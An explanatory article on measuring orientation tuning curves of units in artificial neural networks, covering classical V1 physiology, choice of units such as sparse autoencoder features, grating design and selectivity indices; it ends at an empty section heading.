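# Measuring tuning curves of artificial neurons with synthetic stimuli

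## What a tuning curve is and how it came to be used on artificial networks

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a neuron responds as one property of a stimulus changes, such as the tilt of a bar of light, the pitch of a tone or the direction of the wind. Physiologists have long described sensory neurons with such graphs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained artificial neural networks compute internally, now plot them for the components of those networks. Measuring a curve is fairly easy, but deciding what it shows about the neuron is harder because the answer depends on which property the experimenter varied and how they handled the others.

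*Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against the relevant stimulus parameters. The firing rate is the number of spikes, or brief electrical pulses, per second. Physiologists average it because repeating a stimulus rarely produces the same number of spikes. In the paper's notation, a stimulus value θ produces a response r from a distribution p(r|θ), and the tuning curve f(θ) is the mean of that distribution at each θ. For a neuron in visual cortex, θ may be an orientation, and for certain neurons in the cricket, it is wind direction.

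### Measuring a neuron in visual cortex

Before measuring a tuning curve, a physiologist has to find the neuron's receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence its firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, did this in anaesthetized cats. They placed an electrode near a single cell in the striate cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process visual input), shone a 1° spot of light on one part of the retina after another, and marked where the firing changed. In one cell, light suppressed firing within an upright strip 1° wide and 4° long and increased it in a region on either side.

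In another cell, the excitatory region was in the middle. Hubel and Wiesel laid a slit of light, 1° by 8°, over its centre and rotated it. A horizontal slit produced no response. As the slit approached vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. This is because an upright slit covers much of the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancel. A spot large enough to cover the whole receptive field also produced no response.

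Hubel and Wiesel printed these results as rows of spike traces. Turning traces into a curve requires repeating each stimulus and averaging the responses. In *Orientation Tuning, But Not Direction Selectivity, Is Invariant to Temporal Frequency*, Moore, Alitto and Usrey (2005) recorded from 32 neurons in the visual cortex of ferrets. Their stimuli were gratings, patterns of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Each grating drifted across the screen for 4 seconds, and the screen then went grey for 2 seconds before a grating with a different orientation appeared. The orientations were 12° apart, and the experimenters ran the whole set three to five times before fitting a bell-shaped curve to each neuron's responses. On average, the response fell halfway from its peak to its minimum about 25° away from the peak orientation. A full circle in 12° steps takes 30 gratings,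 so recording one curve takes nine to fifteen minutes.

Orientation-selective cells differ in how much the position of a stimulus matters. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, and a slit must be at the right position and angle to excite it strongly. Turning the slit by more than 5–10° usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Complex cells were equally selective for angle but much less sensitive to position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16° long.

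With a grating, the same difference appears as sensitivity to phase, the position of the light and dark stripes. As a grating drifts over a simple cell, the cell's firing rises and falls with each passing stripe, while a complex cell fires more steadily. To classify their neurons, Moore and colleagues divided the size of the fluctuation at the grating's rhythm by the mean response. They counted a cell as simple if the ratio was above 1 and complex if it was below.

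The classical models described in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2005) show how a cell can be sensitive to a grating's orientation but not its phase. In these models, a simple cell is a single Gabor filter, a patch of sine grating that fades towards its edges. The model multiplies the image by the filter, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. For a grating with phase φ at the filter's own orientation, the sum is A cos φ, which alternates between positive and negative as the stripes move. A complex cell has two such filters, identical except for a shift of a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs. The result is A² cos²φ + A² sin²φ = A², which doesn't depend on φ. It still depends on orientation, because A shrinks as the grating turns away from the filters' orientation.

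Hubel and Wiesel's classification of real cells depended partly on which stimuli they used. They studied 117 of their 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and conceded that further study might have revealed complex properties in some of them.

### Units in an artificial network

An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and then applies a simple rule, called a nonlinearity. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products to get 0.67. Another, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets −3.02 from the same inputs. The nonlinearity in this example is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neurons output 0.67 and 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking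 its inputs from the layer before, and training sets the weights.

A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a channel, which is a map with one number per position. A channel for upright edges, for example, has high values wherever the image contains an upright edge. The number at one position depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because each neuron takes input from several neighbouring neurons in the layer below. Their borders follow from the network's design, so they do not have to be mapped with spots of light.

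In an artificial network, "unit" can refer to a neuron, a channel at one position, or a feature that a second algorithm has learned from the activity of a whole layer. A unit's tuning curve plots its output instead of the firing rate that a physiologist would plot. The preferred stimulus is the one that produces the largest output among those the experimenter tried.

Two other kinds of evidence usually accompany the curve. A dataset example is a natural input together with the response it causes, such as a photograph of a clock whose rim strongly activates a curve-detecting unit. An optimized image, also called a feature visualization, is made by adjusting pixels to maximize the unit's response. For the same unit, it might show many arcs all bending the same way.

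Most disputes over tuning concern invariance. A unit is invariant to a property if its response, or its preference, stays the same when that property changes over a stated range, as when a curve unit responds equally to a red arc and a blue one. A response is equivariant if it changes in a way that matches the change in the input, often by moving to another unit of the same kind. For example, when an arc rotates by 45°, the response moves to a unit whose preferred arc is rotated by another 45°. Convolutional networks are approximately equivariant to shifts by design, since shifting the image shifts the pattern of responses within each channel.

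A claim of invariance should specify which property stays constant and over what range of stimuli. In Moore and colleagues' ferrets, the width of orientation tuning hardly changed when the gratings drifted faster or slower, but the same change of speed often weakened the neurons' preference for one direction of drift over its opposite, and occasionally reversed it. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, explain that model cells have no strict invariance at the stimulus that maximizes the response, because almost any change to that stimulus lowers the response. At an ordinary stimulus, so many changes leave the response unaltered that most have no easy description. In practice, "invariant" has to mean that the response changes little, and the claim has to state how much change is allowed.

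### What the move to a network changes

The most obvious difference between testing biological and artificial neurons is the number of stimuli researchers can use. According to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons, traditional experiments test a neuron with hundreds to thousands of stimuli and may miss the ones it responds to most strongly. Hubel and Wiesel sometimes needed several hours to find a cell's receptive field and work out its best stimulus. Chris Olah, a leading figure in the interpretability of image networks, points out in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that researchers can record the responses of all the neurons in an artificial network to arbitrarily many stimuli, and that it is not unusual to do this with millions of natural inputs.

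The experimenter can also read every weight, and so trace a response back through the layers to the pixels. They can also compute exact gradients, which show how much the unit's response would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Optimized images depend on these gradients. A physiologist doesn't have them, and has to search for a cell's best stimulus by showing stimuli and counting spikes.

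A unit in a trained network gives the same response every time the network is given the same image under the same settings, so one trial per stimulus is enough. This lack of noise also affects how to interpret a tuning curve. People usually label a neuron by the peak of its curve, but Butts and Goldman calculated that which stimuli a neuron with a bell-shaped curve encodes best depends on the noise. With little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37° to either side of the peak, on the steep flanks, where a small change in stimulus causes a large change in response. With four times the noise, they lay at the peak itself. By that reasoning, the peak is a poor summary of a noiseless unit, at least for telling similar stimuli apart.

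Artificial units are only partly free of noise, however. Butts and Goldman count any aspect of the stimulus that θ leaves out as a source of variability. A unit tested with gratings of a single phase and contrast responds identically each time it is shown a given orientation. If phase, contrast and background vary, as they do in photographs, its responses to that orientation vary too.

In both fields, experimenters still have to choose which property to vary, however many stimuli they use. In brains, the shape of a tuning curve can also depend on properties the experimenter did not plot. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* (2023) collects reports of tuning curves that grow taller, rise as a whole, shift their peaks or change width with the contrast of the stimulus, the stimuli that came before it, or the animal's own movement. An artificial network has no bodily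 movement, but contrast and background can distort its curves too. Testing a unit with a million gratings would show a great deal about its response to gratings, but not whether some other kind of image would activate it more strongly.

### From model cells to transformers

Tuning curves were first used on artificial networks in models of the brain. Berkes and Wiskott wanted to know whether complex cells could arise from a single learning principle, that a useful output should change slowly over time. They took moving 16-by-16-pixel windows from 36 nature photographs and had an algorithm find the functions of those windows whose outputs varied most slowly. They then tested the first 100 functions as physiologists test cells, using simulated drifting gratings and the ratio that separates simple cells from complex ones. The highest ratio was 0.16, so all 100 counted as complex, and 98 were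 both insensitive to phase and had a best stimulus that looked like a Gabor filter.

They could compute those best stimuli exactly because each function was a quadratic formula, g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c, where x is the list of pixel values and H, f and c are learned. They searched for the x with the largest g among all inputs of equal overall energy, since without that limit, turning up the intensity could raise the response indefinitely. In their 2006 paper, they credit the idea to neurophysiology, where neurons were commonly characterized by their best stimulus, and warn that such a stimulus can be an atypical input that pushes the function into a state it seldom reaches. They had already found a related problem using gratings, which showed that four of the 100 units had no preferred orientation, even though the best stimulus of such a unit could look like an edge.

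Physiologists later tested AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, for shape tuning. Interpretability researchers took up the method in 2020, when Olah and colleagues on OpenAI's Clarity team published *Zoom In*, the first article in the Circuits series. The series examined individual neurons and the connections between them, and later measured tuning curves for curve detectors. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah credits neuroscientists with valuable lessons but urges careful attention to the differences between the fields.

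By 2026, researchers were also using the assay on models of the brain and on newer network designs. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) tests "digital twins" of mouse V1, which are networks that predict the activity of real mouse neurons. It uses gratings that vary in orientation, phase, stripe width and contrast, much as in classical experiments on mice. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) tests vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and let information pass between all of them from the first layer on. This design does not confine units to small receptive fields, but orientation tuning still appears, with half-widths of roughly 15° to 40°. The ferrets' 25° falls within that range.

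The procedure used by Mohan and colleagues limits the comparison with V1. They show each network 720 gratings, covering 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four phases, and merge the four phases into one value by taking the root mean square of the responses. A unit that responds at only one phase can therefore have a curve of the same shape as a unit that responds equally at all four, so the curves do not preserve the distinction between simple and complex cells.

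## Choosing the unit to record and the stimuli to show it

A physiologist records whichever cell the electrode reaches, but an experimenter studying an artificial network can read every internal value and has to choose which to treat as the unit. This choice can determine the result, because the same layer can look sharply tuned along one set of axes in its activation space and barely tuned along another.

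Mohan and colleagues measured three kinds of unit in their vision transformers. The first was a coordinate of the residual stream, meaning a single number in the list that a transformer keeps for each image patch, or for each word fragment in a language model. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. The second was a neuron in an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that applies a nonlinearity to weighted sums. The third was a feature that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the layer's activity.

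### Coordinates, neurons and learned features

In theory, a residual-stream coordinate is an arbitrary unit to record, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every part of a transformer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so someone could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and have a network that computes exactly the same function. Each coordinate would then hold a different mixture of the old ones, and its tuning curve would change even though the network's behaviour had not. If the axes are arbitrary, a feature should spread over all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each, or about 3% with 1,280 coordinates.

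In practice the axes are not quite arbitrary. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. These outliers disappeared when the experimenters randomly rotated the same activity. They think the most likely cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. A coordinate can therefore stand out for reasons largely unrelated to what it represents. A random rotation is also a good control for a tuning experiment. If randomly rotated coordinates are tuned as often and as sharply as the original ones, the tuning is a property of the whole layer and not of particular coordinates.

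Neurons are arguably more natural units, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's sum separately, so rotating the sums beforehand would change the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes singled out in this way. According to the paper, a privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of stimulus.

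They explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on data where the features were usually present kept only the two most important, while one trained on data where each feature was usually absent stored more than two. Overlapping directions cause interference because reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. But rare features seldom occur together, and a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference.

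Suppose five features have directions spaced 72° apart around a circle, and a neuron's axis lies along the first. The first feature gives the neuron an input of 1, its two neighbours each give cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two each give cos 144° = −0.81. After a ReLU, the responses are 1, 0.31, 0.31, 0 and 0. If the first feature is a vertical edge and a neighbour is green fur, a tuning curve measured with edges alone will look clean and won't show that green fur also drives the neuron. If the neuron's axis instead lies halfway between the edge and fur directions, those two features each give it 0.81, and the neuron prefers two unrelated stimuli equally.

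Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a rotation alone can make them so. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45° from the axes of two neurons, each feature gives both neurons 0.71 of its strength. The features do not overlap, and rotating the axes back would separate them completely. No rotation can do that when there are more features than axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of features rather than neurons. Feature directions must overlap, and a decoder must still be able to recover each feature.

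Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find the feature directions themselves. An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activity x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder, which sums learned directions, weighted by z, to approximate x as x̂. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Each entry of z then serves as a unit. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B language model, using 73,728 features, 32 times the layer's width. SAEs have revealed units that neurons alone did not show. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve detectors found with SAEs that add to a well-studied family.

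Mohan and colleagues mainly use SAE features as their unit because they consider these the closest to having a single meaning. Results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest caution. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real language-model activity, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. An SAE feature with a neat description may therefore not have existed in the network before the SAE was trained.

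Mohan and colleagues fitted their autoencoders to natural images and then showed the network gratings. An autoencoder may reconstruct activity poorly on images unlike those it learned from, in which case the tuning curve describes only the part of the response that the autoencoder captures. Comparing the activity x with its reconstruction x̂ on the gratings would show whether this happened.

Two recent results on language models support recording from neurons again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that tracing computations through MLP neurons works as well as tracing them through SAE features, and takes equally few units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes. Many transcoder features matched a single neuron in input direction, output direction and activity.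 The rest varied with the random seed used in training, although many represented interpretable concepts. MLP neurons are part of the model itself, so different researchers can at least measure the same units.

Single directions, even a perfect set of them, may be the wrong kind of unit for a continuous property such as orientation. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image-classification network, all read from one continuous "curve manifold", a curved region of activity space in which nearby points represent similar curves. Their method learns directions in blocks. The overall size of a block's activity shows that a curve is present, and the position within the block shows which curve it is. On artificial data built from known manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance of a manifold's contribution.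 The standard SAE spread each manifold over many features and explained about 53%. The width of a single SAE feature's tuning curve may therefore depend on how finely the autoencoder has divided the manifold as well as on how precisely the network represents orientation.

The classical model of a complex cell is already a small block of this kind. The combined size of its two filters' outputs does not depend on phase, but the ratio of the outputs does. The model would therefore appear sensitive to phase to someone who recorded only one filter, but not to someone who recorded only the combined size.

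### Where to read the response

Convolutional channels and transformer units have a value at every position, so the experimenter must either pick one position or combine several. Picking one makes it clear which part of the image the unit could respond to, at least in a convolutional network. A central position is safest, because convolutional networks usually pad the image's borders with zeros, and units near the border respond to the padding as well as the stimulus.

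Mohan and colleagues average over all patches instead. This removes the need to place the stimulus precisely, but it can erase a response that takes both signs. For example, suppose a residual-stream coordinate is positive at patches with a light stripe and negative at patches with a dark one. Over a grating with several stripes, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, whatever the phase. Mohan and colleagues square the responses to combine phases, but only after averaging over patches, when most of the response has already cancelled. Squaring at each patch before averaging would preserve the response. Units that cannot go below zero do not have this problem.

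The experimenter must also choose whether to record the pre-activation or the output. Bau Lab's example neuron had an output of 0 at a pre-activation of −3.02, and it would have had the same output at −0.01, so the output can't show whether a stimulus strongly inhibits a neuron or leaves it just short of responding. Transformers often use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output can be slightly negative, but never below about −0.17, so it loses nearly as much of this information.

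The choice between recording the pre-activation and the ReLU output affects the width of the tuning curve as well as its floor. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 2 cos 2θ − 1, where θ is the angle between the grating and the neuron's preferred orientation. The pre-activation falls from 1 at the peak to −3 at 90° and is halfway down at 45°, which is its half-width. The ReLU output also peaks at 1, but it reaches zero at 30° and has a half-width of about 21°. Recording both takes almost no extra work. The output is what later layers receive, and the pre-activation shows what the neuron computes from its inputs, including what suppresses it.

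### Generating a grating

The usual stimulus for orientation is a grating that fades out towards its edges. Mohan and colleagues generate theirs with the formula

G(x, y) = c cos(2πf x′ + φ) exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²)

where x′ and y′ are the image coordinates after a shift and a rotation:

x′ = (x − c_x) cos θ + (y − c_y) sin θ

y′ = −(x − c_x) sin θ + (y − c_y) cos θ

The cosine produces stripes by varying brightness along x′ but not along y′. The stripes are vertical at θ = 0, and increasing θ rotates them. The spatial frequency f is the number of stripe cycles across the image. The phase φ shifts the stripes along x′. At φ = 0 a light stripe runs through the centre, at φ = π a dark stripe does, and at φ = π/2 the centre lies on the boundary between light and dark. The contrast c sets how much the brightest and darkest points differ from the grey background.

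The exponential is a Gaussian window centred on (c_x, c_y). It reduces the contrast to 61% at a distance σ from the centre, 14% at 2σ and 1% at 3σ. Because the window is round, the outline of the stimulus is the same for every orientation of the stripes.

The window has to be wide enough for the stripes. With σ at 0.15 of the image width and f = 1, less than one cycle of the grating is visible, so the stimulus looks more like a blurred spot than a set of stripes. Its average brightness also depends on phase. Over a large image, the formula averages to a value proportional to cos φ · exp(−2π²f²σ²). At f = 1 the exponential is 0.64, so the stimulus lightens the image at φ = 0 and darkens it at φ = π. At f = 5 the exponential is only about 0.00002. A unit that responds only to overall brightness could therefore appear to prefer low frequencies. Widening the window as f decreases, so that every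 grating has the same number of stripes, prevents this but makes stimulus size vary with frequency.

The number of pixels sets an upper limit on f. A grating needs more than two pixels per cycle, so an image 224 pixels wide can carry fewer than 112 cycles. Above this limit, called the Nyquist frequency, the pixels show a different pattern from the one the experimenter specified, an effect called aliasing. For example, vertical stripes at 150 cycles produce the same pixel values as stripes at 74 cycles.

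A vision transformer's patches add a second, lower limit on the grating's frequency. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 14 patches per side, so the stripes can be compared at only 14 positions along a row. Above seven cycles per image, the stripes' shift from one patch to the next no longer identifies their frequency. For example, at ten cycles the stripes advance by 10/14 of a cycle per patch, which is indistinguishable from moving back by 4/14. At 14 cycles, every patch along a row contains the same piece of the grating. This limit applies only to comparisons between patches, because each patch has enough pixels to represent much finer stripes.

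Mohan and colleagues keep f below the patch limit, but they give the maximum as 0.75 · P/2, where P is the patch size. In cycles per image, the limit should be half the number of patches per side. For a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, the two rules happen to give similar maximums. Their formula gives 6 cycles, and half the number of patches gives 5.25 after applying the same safety factor of 0.75. With 32-pixel patches, which one of their models uses, their formula gives 12 cycles, but the image has only seven patches per side, so the limit is 3.5.

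### Counting the stimuli in one design

Their 720 gratings are all the combinations of 36 orientations, four phases a quarter of a cycle apart, and five frequencies. The orientations are 5° apart and cover 180°. Rotating a grating by 180° returns its stripes to the same angle and at most changes its phase to another in the set, so covering 360° would only repeat images. The frequencies rise by a constant ratio, so for a network with 16-pixel patches the corrected limit would put them at 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.5 and 5.25 cycles per image.

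Each unit gives 720 responses. Merging the phases leaves 180, and keeping only the frequency at which the unit is most selective leaves the 36 points of the tuning curve. Moore and colleagues needed six seconds per grating for their ferrets, so showing this set once at that rate would take 72 minutes. A network can process it in a few batches, with every unit recorded at once. Adding properties quickly enlarges the set, though, and three contrasts and nine positions would raise the total to 19,440.

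Whether 5° steps are fine enough depends on the width of the peak. At worst, the true peak lies midway between two tested orientations, 2.5° from each. For a bell-shaped curve with a half-width of 15°, the largest measured response would still be 98% of the true maximum. With a half-width of 3°, it would be 62%. If the orientations were then 12° apart, it could be as low as 6%, and the experimenter would probably call the unit untuned. A second pass with finer steps around the highest point is a quick check.

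Four phases are enough for a unit that adds up its inputs linearly, for the same reason that the model complex cell ignores phase. They are also enough if a ReLU then removes the negative values. They are not enough for a unit with a high threshold, which may respond only over a range of phases narrower than the quarter-cycle gap between them and so respond to none of the four.

### Altering photographs or drawing from scratch

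Instead of drawing gratings, an experimenter can rotate a photograph that activates the unit. This keeps the textures, shading and clutter close to those in the training images. Rotation is simple, but few other properties of a photograph are easy to change. For example, it is hard to change the radius of a curve without altering anything else. Photographs also come without labels for such properties, so the experimenter cannot simply select a series in which the radius increases in even steps.

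Drawing stimuli from scratch lets the experimenter vary any property alone, but the images may be unlike anything in the training data. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that gratings do not capture how their networks process orientation in natural images. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that natural images with the same speed or depth differ from one another far more than the usual laboratory stimuli do. A tuning curve measured with clean drawings may therefore be much narrower and smoother than one measured with photographs.

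Both methods can introduce artefacts that vary with the tested property and look like tuning. Rotating a square photograph by 45° within a frame of the same size leaves 17% of the frame empty, in four corner triangles with strong diagonal edges. An edge detector may respond to those edges instead of to the photograph. Cropping every image to the same circle, or cutting the frame from a larger photograph after rotation, removes the triangles. Rotating by anything other than a multiple of 90° also blurs the image slightly, because the new pixels fall between the old ones. A unit that prefers fine detail can therefore show false peaks at the four angles where the image isn't blurred.

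Drawn shapes have a similar problem. A thin line with hard edges is smooth when horizontal but becomes a staircase when tilted by a few degrees, and the steps add small horizontal and vertical edges that the experimenter did not intend. Drawing the line at several times the final resolution and averaging down softens the steps. Total contrast can also change along with the property under test. For example, an arc spanning a fixed angle gets longer as its radius grows, so it covers more pixels, and a unit that responds to total contrast will seem tuned to large radii. Keeping the summed squared contrast constant controls for this, though it makes long arcs fainter. Some confounds cannot be removed entirely, and the best remedy is to repeat the measurement with a different quantity held constant.

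Stimuli larger than the unit's receptive field cause another error. The receptive field of a convolutional unit is square, and a line through the centre of a square is 41% longer along the diagonal than parallel to a side. A long bar therefore covers more of the receptive field at 45° than at 0°. A round window that fits inside the receptive field avoids this error, as well as the cancellation that kept Hubel and Wiesel's cell silent under a large spot.

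### The dispute over artificial stimuli

Vision scientists have argued for decades over whether simple artificial stimuli can reveal how a visual system works. Two articles in the same 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* present the opposing positions. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) take the goal to be understanding how the brain processes natural stimuli. Most existing knowledge came from simple stimuli with a few adjustable parameters, and they note that a growing number of researchers doubted that these were enough.

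Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, reply that natural images should be used to test models, not to build them. Their main argument is that parts of a natural image tend to occur together, so when a neuron responds, it is difficult to tell whether a given part caused the response or merely accompanied the cause. Statistical corrections require assumptions about what the neuron computes, which is what the experiment is supposed to discover. By 2005, physiologists had added several mechanisms to the classical models of V1, including adjustment to contrast and suppression by stimuli outside the receptive field. Rust and Movshon also argue that physiologists had found all of these mechanisms using bars, gratings and other synthetic stimuli, and none using natural images.

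Later studies support both sides. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* supports Rust and Movshon's caution. Random noise revealed the spatial scale at which retinal cells combine light nonlinearly, but a natural movie did not, because natural scenes contain so little fine detail that blurring it away hardly affected the predictions. On the other side, *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* calls a limited set of simple stimuli inadequate for V1, because individual neurons' responses to gratings there do not predict their responses to natural images.

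Victor (2026) explains in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* why the better choice depends on the neuron. If a neuron simply adds up its inputs, its responses to a basic set of patterns, such as gratings, predict its response to every image. This prediction can fail for a strongly nonlinear neuron, because its response to a combination of patterns can differ greatly from the sum of its responses to each one. If the neuron is also narrowly tuned, most artificial patterns will not activate it, and natural images are a quicker way to find the few patterns that will.

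Even natural images rarely make a neuron respond strongly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, used recordings of about 600 V1 neurons in two macaques, each shown between 34,000 and 49,000 photographs. On average, fewer than 0.5% of the images produced more than half of a neuron's maximum response. A few hundred photographs would contain only one or two such images, which is too few to tell what they have in common.

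Realistic rendering lets experimenters control a stimulus while giving up less realism. *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium at which Movshon spoke, noted that computers can now generate images that look like photographs while the experimenter controls their parameters. The experimenter still has to decide which parameters to vary.

Recording time is not scarce in artificial networks, but the features in natural images are still correlated. If most of the photographs that activate a unit show clocks, we cannot tell from them whether it responds to the round rim, the numerals or the hands. Drawing each part separately is the direct way to find out. Rust and Movshon made an exception for neurons in higher visual areas, where so little was known that natural images might be the only way to begin. Units in the late layers of a network are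 in a similar position. If one of them has a flat tuning curve for gratings, the most likely explanation is that it responds to something else, and photographs are the place to look for it.

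## Turning responses into a curve, a width and a test against chance

Showing a unit a full set of gratings produces one response for every combination of orientation, phase and spatial frequency. An orientation tuning curve has only one value per orientation, so the experimenter has to combine or discard responses from different phases and frequencies. Two studies from 2026 do this in different ways, and the same unit can look tuned under one and untuned under the other. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, which tests digital twins of mouse V1, averages over all phases and frequencies. Mohan and colleagues take the root mean square over phases and then keep only the frequency at which the unit is most selective.

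### Combining the phases

Averaging responses over phase gives a sharply tuned linear unit a flat orientation tuning curve. Suppose its response to a grating of phase φ is A cos φ, where A depends on orientation. Over evenly spaced phases, the responses average to zero at every orientation, even if A is large for vertical gratings and zero for horizontal ones. Their root mean square is A/√2, which preserves the tuning.

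Averaging over phase works better for real neurons because a firing rate can't be negative. A simple cell that responds only during the positive half of the cycle has an average response of A/π, so averaging preserves its tuning. *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, which helped inspire the digital-twin study's gratings, averages over phase to get a tuning profile for both simple and complex cells. But the digital twins' units can take negative values, so some of their tuning may cancel out in the average.

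The root mean square has a different drawback: it discards the sign. If a unit's response is −4 to vertical gratings and 0 to all others, its curve has a peak of 4 at vertical, even though vertical gratings suppress it. A constant offset b also distorts the curve. The root mean square of b + A cos φ is √(b² + A²/2), which is close to b + A²/4b when b is much larger than A. The curve then follows A² instead of A, and a bell-shaped curve loses about 30% of its half-width. The loss of sign doesn't affect Mohan and colleagues' main units, sparse autoencoder features, because they can't go below zero, but it does affect their residual-stream coordinates.

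### The selectivity index

The simplest measure of selectivity compares the response at the preferred orientation with the response at the orientation perpendicular to it. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, showed that this measure is unreliable. They simulated a cell with noisy responses and no orientation preference, averaged ten trials per direction, and obtained an index of 0.58, where 0 means no selectivity. The index was high because the highest point on the curve counts as the preferred orientation even when it is only noise.

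They recommend an index that uses every point on the curve. Each response becomes an arrow whose length is the response r and whose direction is twice the orientation θ. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by their total length:

L = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Doubling the angle makes 0° and 180°, which are the same orientation, point the same way. It also makes perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions, so equal responses to them cancel. The index is 0 if all the arrows cancel and 1 if the unit responds to only one orientation.

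For example, suppose a neuron's responses are 8, 4, 0 and 4 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The doubled angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the arrows for the two 4s point in opposite directions and cancel, which leaves a sum of length 8. The responses total 16, so the index is 0.5. Adding 10 to every response leaves the sum of the arrows at 8 but raises the total to 56, so the index falls to 0.14.

Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, give another interpretation of the index. If the best-fitting cosine is A + B cos 2(θ − θ_pref), where θ_pref is the preferred orientation, the index equals B/2A, half the ratio of the cosine's amplitude to the mean response. They measured 308 neurons without subtracting the spontaneous firing rate, because they wanted to know how much of the whole response changed with orientation. The median index was 0.39, which they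 report as a circular variance (one minus the index) of 0.61.

Artificial units can have negative responses, which may bring the total in the denominator close to zero. Both 2026 studies avoid this by subtracting the lowest response from the whole curve before calculating the index, but this makes the index insensitive to how much the response changes. Responses of 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 are almost flat, and their index without subtraction is 0.0035. Subtracting 9.9 leaves 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. The arrows then add up to a length of 0.14, the total is 0.4, and the index is 0.35. After subtraction, any pure cosine has an index of exactly 0.5, whether it ranges from 0 to 8 or from 9.99 to 10.01.

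After subtraction, the index depends only on the shape of the curve. A single bell-shaped peak scores between 0.5 and 1, with narrower peaks scoring higher. A peak with a half-width of 25°, the average for ferret neurons, scores about 0.74. Turning the same curve upside down, so that the peak becomes a dip, lowers the index to 0.31. If a unit's responses can be negative, this difference is largely arbitrary, because the next layer can reverse their sign with a negative weight. The index doesn't reflect the curve's range, so the range should be reported with it, preferably alongside the range of the unit's responses to photographs.

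The index also misses some kinds of tuning. Responses of 8, 0, 8 and 0 give an index of 0, although the unit distinguishes vertical and horizontal from diagonal. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, used a method that can detect such tuning. They rotated a wedge in 36 steps and split each unit's responses into waves that repeat one to five times per turn. Two repeats indicate orientation tuning, and four indicate a response that recurs every 90°. In ordinary networks trained on handwritten digits, the four-repeat wave was the largest in about 20% of the units they tested.

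### Choosing or averaging the frequencies

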